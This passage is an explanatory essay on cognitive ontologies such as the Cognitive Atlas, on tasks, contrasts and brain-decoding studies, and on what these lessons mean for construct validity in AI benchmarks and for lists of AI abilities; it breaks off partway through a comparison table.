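# Cognitive ontologies as an index to AI evaluation results

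## What is a cognitive ontology, and what was it meant to fix?

A cognitive ontology is an explicit list of the mental processes that psychologists study, the experimental tasks they use to study them, and the relations between the two. Neuroscientists started building such lists in the 2000s, borrowing the idea from genetics, because they had thousands of brain-imaging studies and no dependable way to tell which ones examined the same process. A leading example is the Cognitive Atlas, a public online knowledge base that the psychologist Russell Poldrack and colleagues began in 2008 and described in full in 2011. People who test AI systems now have a similar problem, because they publish scores under labels such as "reasoning" or "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), and two tests with the same label may have little in common.

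### One term, several meanings

By February 2011 PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, listed 2,613 papers that mentioned "working memory" alongside brain imaging, recordings of the brain's electrical activity or studies of brain damage. Poldrack and colleagues pointed out that even with this much evidence, nobody could simply combine the results to settle which parts of the brain support working memory, because the papers did not all use the term in the same sense.

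Patricia Goldman-Rakic, who worked with monkeys, used "working memory" to mean holding information in mind. Her animals saw a target appear, waited through a delay and then moved their eyes to where it had been. Alan Baddeley, who worked with people, defined it in *Working memory* (1992) as a brain system for both temporarily storing and manipulating information. In a typical test, a person listens to a jumble of letters and numbers and repeats them in sorted order. David Olton and colleagues, who worked with rats, used the term for memory of whatever changes over the course of a task, such as which arms of a maze hold food this time. That is roughly what other researchers call episodic memory.

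Researchers also use different terms for the same thing. Many who study the holding of information call it "short-term memory" or "active maintenance", so a search for "working memory" misses their papers, while a search for all three terms returns many irrelevant ones. Usage did not settle afterwards. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2015) collects four definitions of working memory from papers published between 2012 and 2014. One defines it as a process of maintenance, another as a hypothetical system that gives access to information, and another as a capability to memorise, retrieve and use information.

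Poldrack and colleagues also complained that researchers confuse tests with what the tests measure. A task is the activity an experimenter gives a person to do. A construct is an unobservable ability or process, such as working memory, that the experimenter hopes to measure with the task. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Anyone who writes that phrase is making the theoretical claim, probably without noticing, that the task isolates one particular process. The phrase "N-back working memory task" appeared in 99 abstracts. In the N-back test, a person watches a stream of items and responds when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. Other psychologists had by then seriously questioned whether that test measures working memory at all. And when Fred Sabb and colleagues mined the literature on "cognitive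 control" in 2008, they found no task that researchers linked to that construct alone.

### The basic terms, with the Stroop task as the example

In the Stroop task, a person sees words in coloured ink and names the colour of the ink. The experimenter compares three versions of a trial, called conditions. On congruent trials the word matches its ink ("yellow" in yellow ink), on incongruent trials it names a different colour ("yellow" in red ink), and on neutral trials it has nothing to do with colour ("house" in red ink). An indicator is whatever the experimenter records, here response time and accuracy.

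A contrast is a comparison between conditions. The designers of the Atlas allow any function of the conditions to count as one, but it is usually a subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person averages 800 milliseconds on incongruent trials, 700 on neutral trials and 670 on congruent ones:

- incongruent minus congruent = 130 ms
- incongruent minus neutral = 100 ms

The first of these is the usual measure of the Stroop effect. All three raw times include the time it takes to see the word and to speak. The subtraction removes the time that the two conditions share and leaves the extra time caused by the clash.

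This depends on the clash being the only difference between the conditions. Psychologists call this the assumption of pure insertion, and Poldrack and Yarkoni think it is false in many cases and perhaps in most. In their example, an experimenter first has people look at pictures and then has them press a button whenever a new picture appears. The second condition adds the planning of a movement, but it also changes how people watch the pictures. A contrast is therefore better evidence about a construct than a raw score, but it is not a clean measurement of it.

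Psychologists disagree about what the 130 milliseconds measure. Some call the Stroop task an "inhibition task" because they think people must actively suppress the urge to read the word, while others doubt that any active suppression takes place. In the Cognitive Atlas' *Stroop task* entry, contributors have tied incongruent minus congruent to response inhibition and selective attention, and incongruent minus neutral to conflict detection. But the Atlas has a second entry for what is plainly the same test, *color-word stroop task*, where contributors have tied incongruent minus neutral to response inhibition instead.

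In computer science, an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. A taxonomy is a simpler ontology with only one relation, in which narrow categories fall under broad ones. One can file the Stroop task under "attention tasks" in a taxonomy, but one needs more kinds of relation to record that one subtraction within the task bears on attention and another on conflict detection.

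### The structure of the Cognitive Atlas

Poldrack and colleagues gathered an initial vocabulary of more than 800 terms by hand from the literature and sorted them into two lists, concepts (their word for constructs) and tasks. In 2011 the lists held 708 concepts and 196 tasks. They later grew to more than 800 concepts and more than 700 tasks, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*. The lists are separate because people agree about tasks far more than about constructs, and hardly anyone disputes, for example, what the Stroop task is.

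The relations came next. Four of them do most of the work:

| Relation | What it joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is-a | a narrow concept to a broad one | declarative memory is a kind of memory |
| part-of | a component to a whole | memory retrieval is a part of declarative memory |
| measured-by | a concept to a contrast | conflict processing is measured by incongruent minus congruent in the Stroop task |
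| descended-from | a task to an older task | a new variant of the Stroop task descends from the original |

The is-a relation lets a computer draw conclusions that nobody typed in. If A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. It also lets a computer add counts for narrow terms to the counts for broader ones. *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature*, a paper on a text-mining toolkit, used the Atlas this way. Each mention of a narrow term in a document also counted as a mention of the broader term above it, and so on up the hierarchy.

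The descended-from relation arranges tasks in a family tree. Experimenters often alter tasks, so someone has to decide when a variant has become a different task. Poldrack and colleagues count a variant as the same task as long as researchers can still combine its data with the original's in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies).

The main rule of the design is that the measured-by relation links a concept to a contrast within a task, never to the task as a whole. This rule addresses the habit of labelling a whole task a "working memory task". To enter a claim properly, a contributor has to name the comparison that is supposed to isolate the concept, and other people can then dispute that comparison. The Atlas holds little about a task's exact stimuli, instructions and responses, which a parallel project, *The cognitive paradigm ontology*, was set up to describe.

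### The Gene Ontology, and why the Atlas records disagreement

The designers had a successful model in mind. *Gene Ontology* (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000) addressed a naming problem across species. Geneticists who worked on yeast, fruit flies and mice kept separate databases and named genes in their own ways, even when the genes were closely related. This mattered because what researchers learn about a yeast gene often holds for related genes in other species. By comparing a nematode worm's genes with those of yeast, they could already infer the roles of the proteins encoded by about 12% of the worm's roughly 18,000 genes. To transfer such knowledge automatically, they needed the same words for the same roles.

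Biologists used even the word "function" in three ways, for a protein's chemical activity, the larger goal it serves and its place in the cell. So the consortium built a separate ontology for each, called molecular function, biological process and cellular component. They let a term have several parents, so DNA ligation, the joining of broken strands, could be listed under replication, repair and recombination. They also required every link between a gene and a term to have a literature citation and a code for the type of evidence.

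In April 2000 the three ontologies had 4,507 terms in total. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 38,560 terms and nearly 8.9 million annotations, which link terms to gene products, across 5,557 species.

Psychologists could not copy this outright, because psychological concepts go in and out of favour, often without any experiment having refuted them. Geneticists, as Poldrack and Yarkoni put it, are not going to decide in twenty years that one of the four bases of DNA was a mistake. Poldrack and colleagues saw two options. A small group could agree on one ontology, but it would be useless to everybody who did not share their views. The other option, which they chose, was to let the ontology include conflicting views, somewhat as Wikipedia does. The Cognitive Atlas' *Contributor Guide* (2009) allows users to enter any assertion they like, even if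 it conflicts with someone else's. If people mean different things by a term, curators can split it, for instance into "working memory (maintenance)" and "working memory (manipulation)". If two terms mean the same thing, contributors can mark them as synonyms and keep both.

There is a good reason for this besides tact. Poldrack and Yarkoni imagine two researchers who disagree about whether some component belongs to working memory. Each enters the tasks they count as tests of working memory. If only their lists differ, they disagree just about how broadly to use the term, and they can stop arguing. If they also disagree about what a given contrast measures, they can test that.

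It has worked less well in practice. In July 2026 the Cognitive Atlas' *working memory* page still gave a single definition, although the designers had used this very term to show why splitting was necessary. The page listed two dozen tasks under that definition, including a brain-scanning task about movement. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* argues more broadly that most of the relations in atlases of this kind come from psychologists' common sense and not from data. The field also didn't settle on one ontology, which it would have to do for a shared vocabulary to fix the naming problem. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, searched a repository of biomedical ontologies for "memory" and got over 150 terms from 30 of them.

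### A worked fragment: the Sternberg task

The rule about contrasts is easiest to see in a small case. In the Sternberg task a person sees a short list of digits, waits, sees one more digit (the probe) and presses a button to say whether it was on the list. The main finding, as the HED Task Catalog's *Sternberg Item Recognition Task* describes it, is that response time rises in a straight line with the length of the list. As a formula,

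response time = *a* + *b* × *n*

where *n* is the number of digits on the list, *b* is the extra time that each digit costs, and *a* covers everything else, such as seeing the probe and pressing the button.

An experimenter can form two obvious contrasts. The first compares a high load with a low load, such as six digits with two. The difference is (*a* + 6*b*) − (*a* + 2*b*) = 4*b*, so *a* cancels and the result depends only on how much the person is holding in mind. The second compares trials where the probe matches a digit on the list with trials where it does not, at the same list length. If *b* is the same for both kinds of trial, *b* × *n* cancels and leaves a difference in *a*, which plausibly has to do with reaching a decision and may have nothing to do with working memory.

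The corresponding piece of an ontology looks like this:

```
phonological store
    |  part-of
    v
phonological working memory
    |  is-a
    v
working memory ----measured-by----> high load minus low load  ---+


+--- Sternberg task
decision making ---measured-by?---> match minus mismatch      ---+
```

The top half follows Baddeley's theory, in which a store for the sounds of words is one component of memory for language. The question mark shows that Poldrack and Yarkoni offer the link to decision making only as a possibility. Someone who filed the whole Sternberg task under "working memory" would combine both contrasts, and a brain map of working memory made from them would be partly a map of decisions. The load contrast doesn't isolate memory either, because it also picks up the frustration some people feel as the lists grow longer.

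Small changes to a task can matter as much as the choice of contrast. *Is Sternberg’s Memory Scanning Task Really a Short-Term Memory Task?* compares 50 people's scores on the Sternberg task with their scores on other memory tests. When participants also had to recall the list, the task behaved like a test of verbal working memory. Without that requirement, it looked more like a recognition task that draws on visual and spatial memory. Descended-from is meant to record this kind of split.

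The entries in the Atlas fall well short of the diagram. The Cognitive Atlas' *Sternberg Item Recognition Task* entry defines the task as "a working memory task", specifies no conditions, and gives "percent correct" as the only contrast, which it ties to three different constructs. A duplicate entry, the Atlas' *Sternberg delayed recognition task*, has a clearer description but no conditions or contrasts. The software accepted both entries. A rule about contrasts has no effect unless contributors make the effort to follow it, and most of them were volunteers.

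### The same problem in AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An item is one of those questions or problems. An evaluation suite is the collection of benchmarks and other tests that a laboratory or institute runs on a model. The vocabulary above fits benchmarks quite well. For example, in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) analyze GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the indicator is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

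GSM8K lacks a contrast. Its score is the percentage correct in a single condition, as in the poor Sternberg entry, so it mixes reasoning with everything else that a right answer requires. Bean and colleagues mention instruction following and background knowledge, and they found that 21.1% of benchmarks demand a particular output format that can itself be hard for models. Contrasts are possible, however. GSM-Symbolic made controlled changes to GSM8K-style problems and showed that strong performance can degrade. The drop from the original to the altered problems is a contrast in the psychologists' sense.

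Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its label names. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets out several kinds of evidence that evaluators need, beyond the score itself, to judge it: whether the items cover the whole domain, whether scores correlate with scores on related tests but not with those on unrelated ones, and whether they predict behaviour in later use. Repeatable scores are not enough, because a "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic could give a model the same score every time and still leave out most of reasoning.

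Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Authors defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Roughly six in ten benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. This is at least as bad as the state of "working memory" in 2011, and arguably worse, since psychologists had already debated their constructs for decades.

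Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when people take two things to be the same because they share a name. People can easily make this mistake with "reasoning". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that language models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. The paper argues that the skill these tasks test is a necessary part of most of what people call reasoning, and suggests that the older benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to. Someone who disagreed could say that the new tasks test a different ability. Either way, it would be wrong to treat the two sets of scores as interchangeable because both are labelled "reasoning".

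The jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a finding that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlate highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore report a single underlying improvement as progress on both "capability" and "safety". A high correlation does not prove that two constructs are identical (height and weight correlate too), but it does mean that anyone who wants to report them as separate achievements should show that they differ.

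### Four uses for an index

If AI evaluators had something like the Cognitive Atlas, with each test tied to an explicit list of constructs and tasks, they could use it as an index in four ways. Each way requires more of the labels than the one before.

The easiest use is finding comparable tests. Psychologists already do this. *The Experiment Factory*, a collection of online experiments, tags its experiments with Atlas terms so that a researcher can find every one that supposedly measures "risk seeking". Someone evaluating AI could likewise look up existing tests of sycophancy before writing another one. The labels only need to be consistent for this, since a few wrong ones just waste some reading time.

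A coverage audit counts the tests under each category to find neglected ones. The list of categories has to be reasonably complete, because the audit can't reveal gaps in unlisted categories. The is-a relation also has to be sound, or the totals for broad categories will omit tests filed under narrower ones.

Pooling scores is more demanding, because evaluators who average results from different tests, or estimate an effect across them, need reason to think that the tests measure the same construct in comparable ways. A shared label is a reason to check this but does not establish it, as the two Sternberg contrasts show.

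The last use is to predict results on tests that nobody has run yet. If evaluators know how able a system is in each category and which abilities a new task requires, they should be able to forecast the system's score on that task. This only works if the categories correspond to something that drives performance. Labels drawn from custom or common sense could work well for search but fail at prediction. Unlike the other three uses, this one can be tested numerically, by checking whether the forecast is more accurate than a simple guess from the system's average score.

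## Did common labels let brain researchers pool their studies?

Brain researchers have pooled studies under common labels, but only for a small part of their vocabulary. They also found a numerical way, called decoding, to check whether a label remains valid across pooled studies. A researcher trains a statistical model on labelled brain maps from many studies, then tests whether it predicts the right mental process for a map from a study not used in training.

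### How decoding tests a label

The maps come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. A typical map divides the brain into roughly a hundred thousand small cubes and shows how much the signal in each cube differs between two conditions, much as the Stroop contrast shows how much response time differs between two conditions.

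Most brain mapping starts from a known process and looks for the regions that respond. It is tempting to reason backwards as well: this region is active, so the person must be using working memory. Poldrack and Yarkoni use Bayes' rule to explain why this often goes wrong:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of all contrasts involve working memory and that a certain region is active in 90% of those. If the region is active in only 20% of contrasts overall, seeing it active raises the probability of working memory from 10% to 45%. If it is active in 75% of contrasts overall, the probability rises only to 12%. The anterior insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface, is closer to the second case. Researchers have found it active in studies of pain, empathy, sustained attention, error monitoring and the processing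 of speech sounds. They can't estimate how often a region is active overall from one study with two or three conditions. Inferring a mental process from brain activity therefore takes many studies of different processes, with labels that mean the same thing in all of them.

Decoding can also test the labels. Suppose one laboratory uses "response inhibition" for stopping a button press and another uses it for ignoring a distracting word, and the two have nothing in common in the brain. A model trained to predict labels from the first laboratory's maps would do no better than chance on the second's. If it does better, something that goes with the label in the first laboratory's maps is also present in the second's. Failure is harder to interpret, because the laboratories may use the label inconsistently, fMRI may be unable to detect the process, or there may be too few maps to learn from.

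The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC). For a given label, it is the probability that the model scores a random map with the label higher than a random map without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect decoding gives 1. A label with an AUC reliably at 0.55 would therefore count as "better than chance" but be of little practical use.

### Early tests

The first large decoding studies predicted which task a person was doing. Poldrack and colleagues did this with over 80% accuracy for eight tasks in 2009, and with over 50% accuracy for 26 contrasts in 2013. The model often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests it had learned something general about the tasks and not just the quirks of each experiment.

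Naming the mental processes behind a task is harder. Koyejo and Poldrack tried it in 2013, in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI*, with the same number of contrasts. They used 479 brain images and 22 process labels drawn from the Cognitive Atlas and refined by experts. Each image had 3.5 labels on average. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of correct labels by the number of distinct labels in the true and predicted sets combined. If the true labels are vision, working memory and decision making, and the model predicts vision, working memory and audition, it scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Their best model averaged 0.44, against 0.12 for random guesses that followed the frequency of each label.

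This was good evidence that brain images contain information about the labels, but weaker evidence that labels transfer between laboratories. The 479 images covered 26 contrasts, or about 18 images per contrast. Koyejo and Poldrack split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, but they don't describe keeping whole studies out of the training data. A model could therefore have learned to recognise a contrast from other people's images of it, and then returned the labels experts had attached to that contrast.

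In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by training their model on 27 studies and testing it on three others. They repeated this 100 times with different splits of the 30 studies, which together covered 837 people, 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 maps. The model nearly always assigned the right terms to tasks from the studies left out of training. It did better still on new people from studies used in training, so the particular experiment clearly mattered.

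Varoquaux and colleagues used the ontology not only for its labels but also to group terms that experimenters typically compare, such as left and right hand, or faces, places and objects. Without these groups, a model learns to detect "right hand" by comparing right-hand tasks with all other tasks. Most of those don't involve hands, so the model learns to detect any hand movement and labels left-hand tasks "right hand" too. The researchers first trained small models to separate the terms within each group, then combined the results. This beat standard methods that ignored the groups.

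However, almost all their labels described what people saw, heard or did, such as "faces", "human voice" or "left foot". They took these mainly from the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, the parallel project that describes tasks. Only "language" came from the Cognitive Atlas, because too few of the 30 studies overlapped in the higher mental processes. People rarely disagree about whether an experiment showed faces, which is one argument for starting a record with the task. The study therefore showed that pooling works for labels that were never in much dispute.

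The gaps in the list also caused a problem. The model tied "calculation" to a part of the cerebellum that other researchers had linked to working memory. Mental arithmetic uses working memory, but the list didn't include it. When an ontology lacks a category, a model may attribute the missing category's effects to whichever listed category tends to occur with it.

### The NeuroVault test

Romuald Menuet and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*. They used NeuroVault, a website where researchers voluntarily upload brain maps and describe them in their own words. A program labelled each map with the Cognitive Atlas concepts whose exact names appeared in its description, so nobody had to label the maps by hand for the study.

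This gave them 26,000 maps and 96 concepts for training. They tested the model on 6,500 maps from Individual Brain Charting, a project that covers 12 broad experimental protocols. They could find 37 of the concepts in those maps, and the model decoded 35 of them better than chance.

The researchers then repaired the training labels. They wrote rules to extract concepts from the descriptions in the largest collections, correct common errors, expand abbreviations and merge 27 pairs of synonyms. They also used the hierarchy of concepts to add broader terms.

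| | Original labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maps for training | 26,000 | 39,000 |
| Concepts in training | 96 | 106 |
| Concepts tested | 37 | 51 |
| Concepts decoded better than chance | 35 (95%) | 47 (92%) |
| Mean AUC on concepts shared with Neurosynth | 0.71 (14 concepts) | 0.80 (23 concepts) |

Neurosynth, in the last row, is an older tool that takes its labels from the text of articles.

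Merging synonyms helps by removing contradictions from the training data. Suppose researchers describe 100 maps with one term and 100 similar maps with another term for the same process. A model learning the first term gets 100 maps as positive examples and 100 maps that look just like them as negative examples, so it can do no better than give each map a probability of one half. Merging the terms gives the model 200 positive examples instead.

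Missing broader labels do the same kind of damage. A map labelled only "auditory sentence comprehension" also involves auditory perception and language. Unless those labels are added, the map counts as evidence of brain activity without language. A program can add them to thousands of maps by following the is-a relation.

After the repair, Menuet and colleagues could test 51 concepts instead of 37, and typical accuracy improved, but the share of concepts that the model decoded didn't rise. The two tests also differ somewhat. The researchers didn't apply most of the repair rules to the test maps, but they did infer broader terms for those maps, which partly explains the increase in testable concepts.

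Menuet and colleagues report that a map's correct concepts were among the model's first ten guesses 66% of the time. Ten random picks from about a hundred concepts would include any given concept about 10% of the time. The model is accurate enough for a search engine but not for diagnosis.

The model also decoded some concepts that might have seemed too abstract, including arithmetic, decision making and several aspects of language. So labels of this kind can work across laboratories, which the 2018 study couldn't show.

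But Menuet and colleagues could test only 51 of the Atlas's more than 800 concepts. Many descriptions used words that didn't match the Atlas, and many concepts appeared in too few collections for anyone to train on some and test on another. A few concepts may also have no recognisable pattern. Menuet and colleagues wonder, for example, whether anyone could identify "wisdom" from brain activity. In the lecture slides *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition from fMRI mega-analyses*, co-author Thirion (2019) noted that the ontology was incomplete but considered the lack of consistent vocabulary a bigger limitation.

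### Why some labels failed

"Working memory" was one of the two concepts that the model could not decode from the original labels. The model failed on it because laboratories had used the label for different comparisons. Lack of data does not explain the failure, since frequent concepts were not generally easier to decode than rare ones.

Researchers usually isolate working memory by measuring brain activity during the 2-back version of the N-back test and subtracting activity during the 0-back version, in which a person responds to a fixed target and hardly has to update memory. This removes the activity that comes from looking and pressing buttons. Researchers had applied the label "working memory" to this contrast, to 0-back minus a resting baseline, and to tasks in which people merely had instructions to follow.

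*On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* describes 18,070 maps in NeuroVault from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-scanning study. Eight conditions in this collection are labelled "working memory", each compared with a baseline. Four are 0-back conditions, which barely test working memory, and the other four are 2-back conditions, which still include all the looking and button-pressing. Each map is usable if one knows which contrast it shows, but a model can't determine that from the label alone.

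The Atlas's rule about contrasts would have helped here, but probably not completely. Menuet and colleagues inspected the maps for the contrast 2-back minus 0-back and found that some lacked the expected frontal and parietal activity.

Baselines varied in other studies too. One laboratory compares its task with a closely matched control task, while another compares it with staring at a cross. Either choice can suit the study's question, but the second leaves much more activity in the map. Menuet and colleagues got better results when they discarded all the negative values, which often reflect whatever people were doing in the control condition. They recommend that researchers upload more contrasts from each study and describe them more precisely.

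The faces problem is more worrying because a model can have it and still score well. Experimenters usually test emotion perception by showing people emotional faces, so the model confused emotion perception with face perception, and its map for emotion missed the importance of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. It identified face *recognition* largely by activity related to the right hand, because people in those experiments commonly press a button with it. Menuet and colleagues expect their model to do badly on an experiment that tests emotion perception with stories about happy or sad people.

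A model can therefore pass the test because laboratories use the same protocol, even if they aren't measuring the same construct. The choice of test data made this more likely. Individual Brain Charting was new to the model, but it includes tasks copied from the Human Connectome Project, whose maps were among the training data. Tests on other collections gave comparable results, which suggests that the finding didn't depend on the choice of study, but those collections also contain many standard experiments. Testing whether "emotion perception" transfers as a construct would require training on faces and testing on stories.

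AI evaluators could make the same mistake. Suppose nearly every sycophancy test has a user state a wrong opinion and then ask a question. Results might agree across laboratories because the tests share a format, but nobody would learn how a model responds when a user shows it a bad poem.

### Pooling without common labels

Researchers can also pool studies without agreeing on any labels. Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition across Brain-Imaging Studies*, combined 40,000 brain maps from 35 studies and kept each study's own condition names, 545 in total. Their model has three layers. The first two are shared by all the studies and compress each map into 128 numbers. The third is separate for each study and assigns the map to one of that study's conditions.

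This improved decoding for 28 of the 35 studies, with an average gain of 5.8%. Small studies gained most, which is useful because many brain-imaging studies scan fewer than 30 people. Decoding got slightly worse for the Human Connectome Project, which has 900 people, presumably because the much smaller studies added little useful information.

So an ontology isn't necessary to learn more from each study, which is a serious point against building one, given how much expert labour the labels require. But Mensch and colleagues tested their model on new people from the same 35 studies, as its design requires. A new study would need its own last layer, trained on its own labelled maps, before the model could make predictions about it. Even then, the model would predict only condition names from that study. Someone who wants to know whether two laboratories have measured the same process needs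 a name that applies to both, or at least a way to translate between their names.

### Does free text now do the ontology's work?

Researchers can also avoid manual labelling by taking labels from the text of published articles. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, does this for thousands of studies. It collects the terms that each article uses often, such as "pain" or "attention", and the coordinates of peak brain activity listed in the article's tables. For each term, it can then identify the brain regions that are reported more often in articles that use the term than in other articles.

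The program makes many errors on individual articles, and it doesn't distinguish coordinates that mark increases in activity from those that mark decreases. Yarkoni and colleagues accepted these errors so they could cover more studies, and by 2015 the database included more than 10,000. Luke Chang and colleagues had already used Neurosynth to make progress on the anterior insula in 2013, showing that nearly every kind of task activates this region but that the association is strongest for task-switching and response inhibition.

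Neurosynth was much worse than the model of Menuet and colleagues at labelling NeuroVault maps, with a mean AUC of 0.62 against 0.80 on the 23 concepts that both covered after the label repair. This comparison is a bit unfair, as Menuet and colleagues acknowledge, because Neurosynth was trained on thousands of terms and might have done better with a different vocabulary. It was also trained only on peak coordinates, which leave out most of what a full map contains.

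Meudec, Dockès and colleagues (2026), in *Peaks2Image*, addressed the second problem. They first trained a model to reconstruct whole brain maps from their peaks, using NeuroVault maps without labels. They then applied it to the coordinates in 19,000 articles to get an approximate map for each article. They labeled each map with the terms that were unusually prominent in the article's text compared with other articles. They trained a decoder on these reconstructed maps and tested it on about 47,000 real maps from NeuroVault.

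The decoder identified 91 of 108 terms better than chance, without training on any NeuroVault labels. That is nearly twice as many terms as Menuet and colleagues had decoded, although the success rate was lower (84% compared with 92%) and the test maps were different. In one respect, the result is also better evidence that the terms have a shared meaning, because the people who wrote the articles and the people who uploaded the maps had mostly chosen their words for their own purposes, and their usage still matched at least roughly for 91 terms.

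So free text can now supply the training labels. Menuet and colleagues had earlier tried to guess missing labels from NeuroVault descriptions using word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. This didn't improve their results, and they went back to hand-written rules.

The 2026 study still used the ontology to mark the decoder's answers. Meudec and colleagues repaired the *test* labels by mapping different wordings to one concept and adding broader terms from the Cognitive Atlas, as Menuet and colleagues had done. Without this, a decoder that answered "language" for a map labelled "sentence comprehension" would lose marks for a correct answer. The hierarchy also helps interpret failures. The decoder did slightly worse than chance on "mental arithmetic", with an AUC of 0.45, but scored 0.79 on "arithmetic processing", a broader term. Meudec and colleagues don't think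 their method is accurate enough to replace careful annotation of public data, and they expect researchers will need such annotation to train and check any future automatic labelling.

Michael Riedel and colleagues had compared the two approaches more directly in *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature*. They took 2,633 articles that trained experts had labelled by hand, and tried to predict the labels from either ordinary words in the text or Cognitive Atlas terms. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, penalizing both wrong and missing labels. With full articles, ordinary words scored 0.65 and Atlas terms 0.60. With abstracts alone, Atlas terms scored slightly higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.49. An ontology seems to help a little with short texts but to discard useful information from longer ones.

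When the model labeled full articles, the words it relied on most were often names of brain regions. That is fine for sorting articles. But if a researcher then uses the labels to find out which regions support a process, the reasoning is partly circular, because the region names helped determine the labels.

Many researchers now use the Cognitive Atlas to filter Neurosynth's vocabulary, which includes many terms that have nothing to do with mental processes. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) cut 1,334 Neurosynth terms to 124 this way, to avoid choosing terms that suited the study. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* (2026) did nearly the same and kept 125. A filter is more useful with newer text-based tools because their vocabularies are larger. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* describes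 one such tool that can also handle rare terms.

Text labels also describe a whole article rather than its separate results, and more text won't fix that. Meudec and colleagues had to merge all the coordinate tables in an article because they had no simple way to tell which table went with which part of the text. An article that reports one contrast for memory and another for decision making therefore yields a single map with both labels. An AI evaluator who labelled benchmarks automatically from the papers that introduce them would have the same problem. A paper with five subtests would give all five the same labels, and somebody would still have to work out what each one measures.

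## Which lists of abilities have been proposed for AI systems?

Labeling AI tests by ability requires a list of abilities. Researchers have proposed several, and the four main ones have between 9 and 14 categories each. These lists draw heavily on human psychology and overlap on obvious categories such as vision. They differ on where one ability ends and the next begins, and none bases its divisions on data about how AI systems perform.

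### Where the categories come from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities, is the list with the most data behind it. Psychologists built it by giving many different tests to many people and checking which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on a vocabulary test usually do well on a general-knowledge quiz, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists would then put vocabulary and general knowledge in one group and rotation in another. They call this method factor analysis, and each group a factor. CHC theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

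The number of broad abilities depends on the version. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists ten. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has 16, including smell, touch and movement.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, and leaves out physical abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

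Their ten domains differ slightly from the ten in Hernández-Orallo's table, which has one factor for storing and retrieving long-term memories and two for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues split the memory factor and merged the speed factors. Working memory is another domain, so memory makes up 30% of their score and speed 10%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but keeps only five domains, and gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight. A language model with full marks in the other four domains and no body would score 50%. So two evaluators can start from the same theory and get very different results.

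Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, present Google DeepMind's list of ten "faculties". They drew on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and managing one's own thinking)
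- executive functions (such as planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks)

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties, which combine several basic ones. Burnell and colleagues divide most faculties further into abilities and sub-abilities, and cite research on humans for nearly all of them. They hypothesize that these ten faculties cover what a general system needs.

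Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced an older list of 14 abilities in 2019. They merged categories from human intelligence research, animal cognition, the subject areas of an AI journal and two earlier lists of skills for general AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This rule is sensible for machines, but it is based on argument rather than measurement. It also doesn't limit the number of abilities, because one can imagine a system with almost any combination of strengths, so they had to balance it against keeping the list manageable.

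The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They consist of nine scales with five levels each, and experts judge which level current AI has reached.

| List | Categories | Where they come from | What gets a label or score | Evidence for the divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 | CHC theory | an AI system, in points out of 100 | correlations among people's test scores |
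| Burnell and colleagues (DeepMind) | 8 basic, 2 composite | psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | an AI system, ranked against a sample of people | published research on human cognition |
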